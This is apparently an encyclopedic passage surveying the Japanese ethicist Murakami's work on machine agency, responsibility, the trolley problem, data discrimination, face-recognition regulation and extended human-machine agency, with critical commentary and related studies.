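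The main problem in the paper is how to tell one agent from another. Suppose a person places stones on a Go board as a program directs. The person is to blame for putting a stone in the wrong place, but not for a terrible move, because the program chose it. The old idea that each act has its own responsible agent still works here, but it is harder to apply when the system making the choices exists in many copies. If copies of one driving system interact on the road and something goes wrong, the fault may lie in a single car or in all of them. Some systems also pool what many copies have learned separately. Murakami asked whether it is enough to repair the system and go on using it, but did not offer a test for telling a local fault from a general one.

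Copies can also violate the independence of agents that the 2004 logic requires, although Murakami does not mention this. Two identical programs given the same input may always make the same choice, so combinations in which they choose differently would be impossible.

Murakami argued that society decides what counts as conscious, in answer to the objection that machines cannot be agents because they are not conscious, and that responsibility therefore always rests with people. On this view, an agent does not need to be alive, but it does need a name that everyone uses for it, so that people can form shared expectations about it. Murakami also thought that if society gave an AI system legal personality, nobody would need to settle whether it was conscious. This second point is more convincing than the first. Companies already have legal responsibilities although few people think they are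 conscious, which suggests that responsibility does not require consciousness but does not support the idea that naming something makes it conscious.

Murakami then sorted moral problems into four levels by how much of the problem somebody has already defined:

1. The standard of value is given, and the system looks for the best option.
2. The possibilities are given, and the system works out their value.
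3. The problem is given, but the system must decide which possibilities to consider.
4. The system must decide what the problem is in the first place.

Machines are good at level 1. For level 2, Murakami cited the 2004 axioms and Bringsjord's software as existing work, so the application that was "not mine" in 2007 had become part of Murakami's own argument. Real problems are mostly at levels 3 and 4, since a hospital robot, for example, isn't given a list of two possible actions and four ranked outcomes.

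Often science cannot supply the missing information either. Measuring the risk of a very rare accident, for instance, may take an impractical number of trials. People deal with such cases by agreeing on what to do, and Murakami concluded that a moral machine must fit into that process. A fully autonomous one would be no more acceptable than a selfish person who refuses to communicate. So the system has to present its results in a form people can understand, which Murakami called human readability, and laws and guidelines have to set out how agreement is reached. Murakami applied this only to machines that operate among people, not those in closed factories or on uninhabited planets. AI might also help people agree by estimating risks that were previously too hard to calculate.

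This differs greatly from the hospital case, in which Bringsjord and colleagues had people choose the code and resolve what the prover could not. Murakami wanted public agreement at every stage from design to use. But the paper does not explain what should happen when people fully understand a system's output and still disagree.

Murakami's 2023 lecture slides reproduce questions from Tohoku's 2016 open day on the same theme, including whether people can delegate moral judgement to AI and whether AI can set the problem itself.

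### Education and policy

Much of the grant's work concerned teaching. In *The Information Ethics Education in our Future* (2015), Tatsumi, Murakami and Otani started from the forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence around 2045. They asked what information ethics would still apply then and how people could learn it. In 2017, the three and Yasunari Harada followed this with "Ethics of Information Education for Living with Robots", which moved the subject of ethics teaching from computers to robots. They presented it at ETHICOMP, a computer ethics conference, and published it in the *ORBIT Journal*. Murakami spoke at ETHICOMP in 2018 about household robots and privacy in Japan.

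Murakami and Tatsumi also took part in a trial of moral dilemmas for a planned system to support moral education, which they and two colleagues presented in March 2017. The grant's final report recommends choosing dilemmas to suit each group of learners. The team had not yet sorted the dilemmas by educational level but hoped to do so.

According to KAKEN, Murakami was also a co-investigator from 2016 to 2019 on *Updating the concept of morality based on science*, a project led by the philosopher Minao Kukita (久木田水生) of Nagoya University. In a conference paper from around 2015, Kukita had described machine ethics, citing Bringsjord as an example, as resting on the idea that moral judgement is an algorithmic calculation, and had warned of serious problems in putting it into practice. Murakami expressed some of the same caution in the 2016 paper, but still treated the logic as useful for problems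 that people have already defined.

Policymakers were taking up similar questions. According to Arisa Ema and Katsue Nagakura's *「倫理的に調和した設計」の論点整理* (2018), universities, government bodies and non-profit organisations began discussing AI and ethics around 2015. From November 2016 to March 2017, the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) supported a study of whom to blame when an AI system's judgement causes harm. JST's *Consideration and suggestion on the concept of "responsibility"* lists developers, users and the AI itself as candidates, and discusses whether blame is appropriate at all. On 14 March 2017, Murakami joined a panel at the communications ministry's international forum on the "AI network society" at the University of Tokyo, where she spoke about Japan's need for education in the ELSI of AI.

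The SITE group later proposed a survey of the field for engineers. Murakami's *Trends in Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) summarised the guidelines and ethical issues of AI research communities, then gave a short list of the ethical and philosophical theories behind them.

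## Arguments about AI ethics since 2018

Since 2018 Murakami has written and spoken mostly about harms that AI systems already cause. In the subtitle of a 2018 survey for engineers, Murakami argued for the significance of the philosophy of technology in research and development. Murakami published a second survey, 人工知能の倫理と社会 ("The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Society"), in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) in March 2019. JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 34 No.2* (2019) also included a special issue on automating moral judgement. The fullest statement of Murakami's own positions is an autumn 2023 lecture at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST).

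### The trolley problem and the Moral Machine

In 2023 Murakami returned to the trolley problem, the subject of the 2016 talk, and argued that even calling it "difficult for AI" trivialises AI ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* gives this some support. The main practical debates it lists are about privacy, human autonomy, automated decisions, human-machine interaction and employment, and most of these do not involve choosing whom to kill.

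Murakami cited the trolley problem as a case where utilitarian judgement goes wrong. Utilitarianism favours whatever makes as many of the people affected as happy as possible. A machine could apply it by using a single payoff function to give every outcome a number, then choosing the outcome with the highest number. Murakami contrasted utilitarianism with duty ethics, which asks whether an act fulfils a duty, and virtue ethics, which asks whether it befits a virtuous person.

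Showing the failure takes a second case, because most people would divert the trolley, which is also the choice the payoff function ranks highest. Philippa Foot, who introduced the problem in 1967, compared the driver of a runaway tram with a judge who can stop a deadly riot by framing an innocent person. In both cases one person dies instead of five, so a function that only counts deaths gives the same result for both, but few people think the judge may frame the innocent person.

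Murakami described the doctrine of double effect as a practical compromise for people caught in such conflicts. In Murakami's version, people are responsible for the results they intend, but not for side effects they merely foresee. The driver does not intend the death on the other track, whereas the judge's plan requires the innocent person to suffer. The usual doctrine also requires the good to be in proportion to the foreseen harm. Without that condition, the doctrine would excuse a company that releases a system knowing it will injure some users, as long as the company does not aim to injure them.

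The Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The possible victims differ in number, age, sex and other respects. In 2023, Murakami criticised the site for collecting training data based on personal attributes and for placing a mental burden on participants that called for ethics review beforehand. Murakami also thought the site was based on a misunderstanding of the trolley problem, because the point of the problem is that one cannot choose, which makes it meaningless to set as a task.

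Edmond Awad and colleagues defended the method in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), which analyses about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. They argued that self-driving cars will have to divide risk between people, and that expert agreement will be of little use if the public rejects the result. They did not want the majority to decide. In 2017 a German government commission had ruled out choosing victims by personal features such as age, and Awad and colleagues thought policymakers who adopt such a rule should know that many people strongly prefer to spare the young. They also reported that MIT's ethics board had approved the study.

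That approval meets the demand for review, but it does not show that the burden on participants was small. The defence also weakens the objection about training data, since a survey can inform public debate without training any car. Murakami's point about impossible choices applies better to a driver with half a second to react than to engineers, who set a car's behaviour long in advance. Even in ordinary traffic, a car that moves away from a cyclist may move closer to a lorry, so the engineers must decide how to share the risk.

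Murakami instead proposes designing institutions so that people do not face such choices. The model is the German Ethics Council, a body established by law that advises Germany's government and parliament. Its 26 members include philosophers, clergy, doctors and scientists. Murakami summarised its approach as putting the legal order before the greatest collective benefit. Under this approach, legislators should not make laws that people cannot keep, because this destroys trust in the law, and they should prepare rules in advance so that nobody on the spot has to make an ethically impossible choice. Murakami's examples of such choices were the trolley problem and deciding which patients get ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

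Preparation, such as lower speed limits or a larger stock of machines, can make these choices rarer. But a severe enough epidemic will use up any stock, and then either the rules or the doctors must determine who gets the next machine. Murakami also cited Germany's ban on using attributes such as sex and ethnicity as criteria in self-driving cars. Such a ban can stop a car from favoring the younger pedestrian, for example, but it doesn't determine where the car should steer instead.

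### The total good and individual rights

In 2023, Murakami's objection to a single payoff also led to a political warning about a "new totalitarianism". Murakami defines totalitarianism as justifying the violation of individual rights for the benefit of the whole, and argued that AI and data science amount to a new form of it if they are used only to maximise total benefit and violate individual rights in doing so. Using them ethically therefore requires some mechanism that protects individuals.

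The definition is broad enough to cover quarantines and the compulsory purchase of land for a railway. Both restrict people's freedom for the general good, but few people would call either totalitarian. The warning is more convincing when applied to systems that give rights no weight. For example, a benefits office might use software that reduces fraud overall but wrongly cuts off a few hundred families. If the only target is total savings, the software is a success, and nothing in its design gives the office a reason to look for those families. A right to an explanation and an appeal would give the office a reason to do so.

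As an example of legal protection, Murakami quoted the EU's general ban on processing data about people's ethnicity, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, and biometric data that identifies them. The ban has exceptions, including explicit consent. Murakami offered the audience two positions on state surveillance. One accepts harm to a minority for the sake of the majority's safety, and the other limits surveillance to protect everyone's freedom. The argument about totalitarianism clearly supports the second, but Murakami left the audience to decide.

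Murakami had approached the same theme in 2022 through Hannah Arendt's phrase "the banality of evil", which describes how ordinary officials can do great harm by doing their jobs without thinking. NII lists two talks that year on a digital version of this idea, one subtitled "discrimination and social prejudice in an AI and data science society".

### Discrimination through data

In 2023 Murakami argued that discrimination can enter a system when people design its data, collect that data or operate the system. The argument starts from physical design, where a tunnel too low for buses keeps out people who cannot afford a car, whatever its builders intended. Murakami also drew on the social model of disability, which locates disability both in a person's body and in the barriers that stop that person taking part in society.

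Names are an example of how this happens in data design. Some Japanese passports give the name a person commonly uses in brackets after the legal name. The international rules for passport data do not provide for brackets, and this causes trouble at borders. Japan's vaccination certificate app could handle such names in its domestic version but not in the one for travel abroad. Some countries do not limit the length of names, so their citizens can run out of boxes on an immigration form.

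Murakami proposed changing the fields and no longer accepted cost as a reasonable excuse for leaving them as they were. In the lecture, Murakami cited at least fifteen countries that allowed an X for sex or gender in passports. One of them, the United States, reversed its policy in 2025, so the availability of a field may still depend on who is in government, even when software can easily support it.

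Face recognition was Murakami's main example of bias in data collection. American systems had been trained mostly on pictures of white men and made more errors with everyone else. Chinese systems had been trained on more Asian faces and were better at telling them apart, but Murakami said that the authorities used them to identify people's ethnicity in support of assimilation policies. Collection can also harm the people who produce the data. Murakami mentioned a research paper rejected on human rights grounds because online workers had been paid too little for their work on it.

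Murakami concluded that no technology could yet remove the prejudices that systems learn from society, and that removing them was probably impossible. But some measured gaps have narrowed a great deal. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini reported on three companies whose software guessed people's sex from photographs. The companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points after an earlier audit published them.

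But reducing one kind of error does not make a system fair in every sense. Suppose a bank uses software to flag applicants who will not repay a loan. In each of two groups, it flags 80% of those who will not repay and 10% of those who would.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would not repay | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 89% | 67% |

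The error rates are equal, but a flag is much less reliable for someone in group B. If the bank makes flags equally reliable, the error rates will differ. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that risk scores face this kind of conflict unless the groups have the same underlying rate or the predictions are perfect.

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues tested eight language models that developers had trained to avoid prejudice. The models seemed fair when asked directly, but still linked groups with stereotypes in indirect tests. Murakami was therefore probably right that bias cannot be removed completely, but wrong if this means that correcting it achieves little.

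The lecture noted that Europe had responded by prohibiting the use of problematic data. This prohibition has limits too, because other data can stand in for the prohibited data, as a postcode often does for ethnicity. Auditors may also need the sensitive data to check whether a system discriminates, and the EU's AI Act makes an exception for that purpose.

### Problems that need political answers

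Murakami's strongest claim in 2023 was that people must not try to solve certain problems technically. In the Chinese example, for instance, an engineer could treat poor recognition of Asian faces as a fault and correct it with more data, but the better system would make ethnic surveillance easier. Murakami called AI ethics a matter of "trans-science", the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term for questions people can ask of science but science cannot answer.

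Engineers still have work to do, such as rewriting passport forms, but Murakami argues that society must first decide what it wants and sometimes change its institutions. In this process, ethicists first describe the social problem and formulate norms. Lawyers then work out whether existing law covers the problem and draft new law if it does not. Experts also need to know when they are contributing to discrimination. Medicine has long had a professional code and expels doctors who break it. Murakami thought that computing had no complete equivalent despite its influence, and called for urgent legislation.

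Murakami used face recognition as an example of what such rules might look like. San Francisco banned police from using it in 2019, and Portland extended a ban to private businesses in 2020, but American regulation later weakened to partial limits. Murakami considered Japan's rules lax and asked whether Europe would keep accepting them as adequate, noting that Switzerland had left Japan off its list of countries with adequate data protection. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few serious purposes. California's three-year ban on using face recognition with police body cameras lapsed in 2023.

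### People and machines as one agent

When a person and a machine cause harm together, it is difficult to decide who is responsible. From 2019 Murakami developed an account of "extended agency", which treats the two as one system. A talk on moral evaluation under this account won a best paper award at a management conference that year, and a 2020 talk described human and machine as an integrated system. *Reconstructing Agency from Choice* (Murakami, 2023) presents the philosophical case for the account. Morioka (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Philosophy*, explains that the contributors to the collection had finished their papers in spring 2020.

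Andy Clark and David Chalmers had argued that if someone relies on a notebook as readily as on memory, the notebook is part of that person's mind. Murakami applied this to action, holding that the things people rely on this readily when they act are part of the agent. Trained musicians play an instrument as though it were part of the body, without having to think about how to hold it. Commuters use the railway with as little hesitation, though they neither own it nor set its timetable. Acting need not involve bodily movement, as when a regulator knows that a drug may be harmful and fails to withdraw its approval.

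Stit logic starts with agents and gives each of them a partition. Murakami's formal model starts with choices instead, and restores the branching time that the 2004 model left out. A choice at a given moment is a partition of the histories passing through that moment, so "choice" now means the whole set of options. An agent is defined as a series of choices along one history, without any mention of a body.

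The philosopher Yasuo Nakayama had already proposed that agents can include tools, but in his account every such agent has a core agent that contains no smaller agents. Murakami thought there might be no such core, because the parts of a system can depend on one another in a circle. For example, a driver follows a navigation system that is reacting to the driver's turns.

Murakami pointed out that if each agent is tied to one history, the Hanna who brought heavy shoes and the Hanna who left them at home are different agents, so "Hanna should have left the heavy shoes at home" seems to make no sense. Murakami proposed identifying people in two ways. Agents on different histories are distinct as causes, but people can treat them as the same person when justifying or criticising actions. This second kind of identity has to be socially shared. Murakami therefore rejected the transhumanist idea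 that a person could survive as a copied mind, like a phone account restored to a new handset, because that idea leaves out social recognition.

This theory has to rely mostly on social recognition to determine what counts as an agent. Under the formal definition, one of Hanna's choices followed by one of a stranger's is also an agent, and only convention excludes it. After a crash, the driver and the carmaker may disagree about where the agent's boundary lies, and the model provides no way to resolve this.

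*Moral Evaluation over an Extended Agency* (Murakami 2021) added duties to the model. The model ranks the options in each choice by utility value, as Horty had done, and Murakami intended it to cover groups that include robots or AI systems and that form, change and dissolve. This ranking is in tension with the later criticism of a single payoff, although it could in principle reflect rights as well as total benefit. Overlapping agents are also a problem, because the 2004 logic requires agents to choose independently. If a driver is one agent and the driver with the car is another, they cannot do so.

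In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues also treat a person using AI as a hybrid system, but focus on how AI affects the person. They argue that AI can widen what a moral agent can do, but can also undermine the agent's autonomy and so reduce their responsibility. This is a problem for Murakami's principle, because relying on AI without hesitation may be a sign that the person has stopped checking it.

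### Projects and supervision up to 2026

All of Murakami's grant projects since 2018 have had other leaders. They include studies of human dignity (2018 to 2022) and of literacy in a "post-truth" age (2019 to 2022), and a project on dating Byzantine castles whose keywords include drones and machine learning (2020 to 2023). NII lists three that were still running in 2026:

- Takushi Otani leads a project from 2024 to 2026 on an information ethics that encourages liberty and tolerance. Its title calls for going "beyond governance ethics", and digital authoritarianism appears among the keywords for Murakami's joint research.
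- Hirotsugu Ohba (大庭弘継) leads one at Rikkyo from 2025 to 2027 on public perception of dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Murakami had questioned in a 2019 talk whether "autonomous machines versus humans" was the right way to frame this subject.
- Kazuhiro Aoyama (青山和裕) of Aichi University of Education leads one from 2025 to 2028 on AI that monitors pupils' activity in class through non-invasive measurements, and on training teachers.

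The classroom project will have to deal with a problem that Murakami raised in 2023, which is that a school's power over its pupils can make their consent invalid. Sweden had fined a school on these grounds in 2019 for using face recognition on pupils. The problem also applies to contactless sensors, because pupils may be in no position to refuse being recorded.

Murakami also supervises doctoral research on AI in criminal justice. *刑事司法分野への AI 導入の可能性* (浦東 2026) reports a fiscal 2025 study in which members of the public discussed AI judges at a "philosophy café". Support for AI judges was 56.7% in general, but 11.7% for cases where people expect a judge to show empathy, such as those involving poverty. Participants were more favourable in cases of wrongful conviction, where they valued consistency. For the death penalty and other irreversible decisions, their main concern was who would take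 responsibility.

The two percentages would fit a group of 60, with 34 people in favour at first and 7 later. People who choose to attend a philosophy discussion may also differ from the wider public, so the drop is more informative than either percentage. *Psychological Features of Dispute Content and Public Acceptance of AI in Legal Adjudication*, a separate study from Kansai and Osaka universities, also found that acceptance varies with the kind of dispute.

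浦東 also analysed about 670,000 YouTube comments on crime videos. Comments that expressed fear of crime or a wish for harsher punishment were more likely to attract likes. The data came from one platform over one year, and the study did not establish why this happens.

These are the student's findings, and they do not show whether Murakami favours AI judges. However, Murakami is listed last among the four authors on a 2026 article in the journal *AI and Ethics* about the café discussions. The student concludes that courts should divide tasks between people and AI, with people making the final decision in irreversible cases. This is compatible with Murakami's call for institutions that settle responsibility in advance.

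A limited web search found no statement by Murakami from 2025 or 2026 on generative AI or catastrophic risk. The search may have missed some, since NII's list of Murakami's talks and publications stops at 2023.
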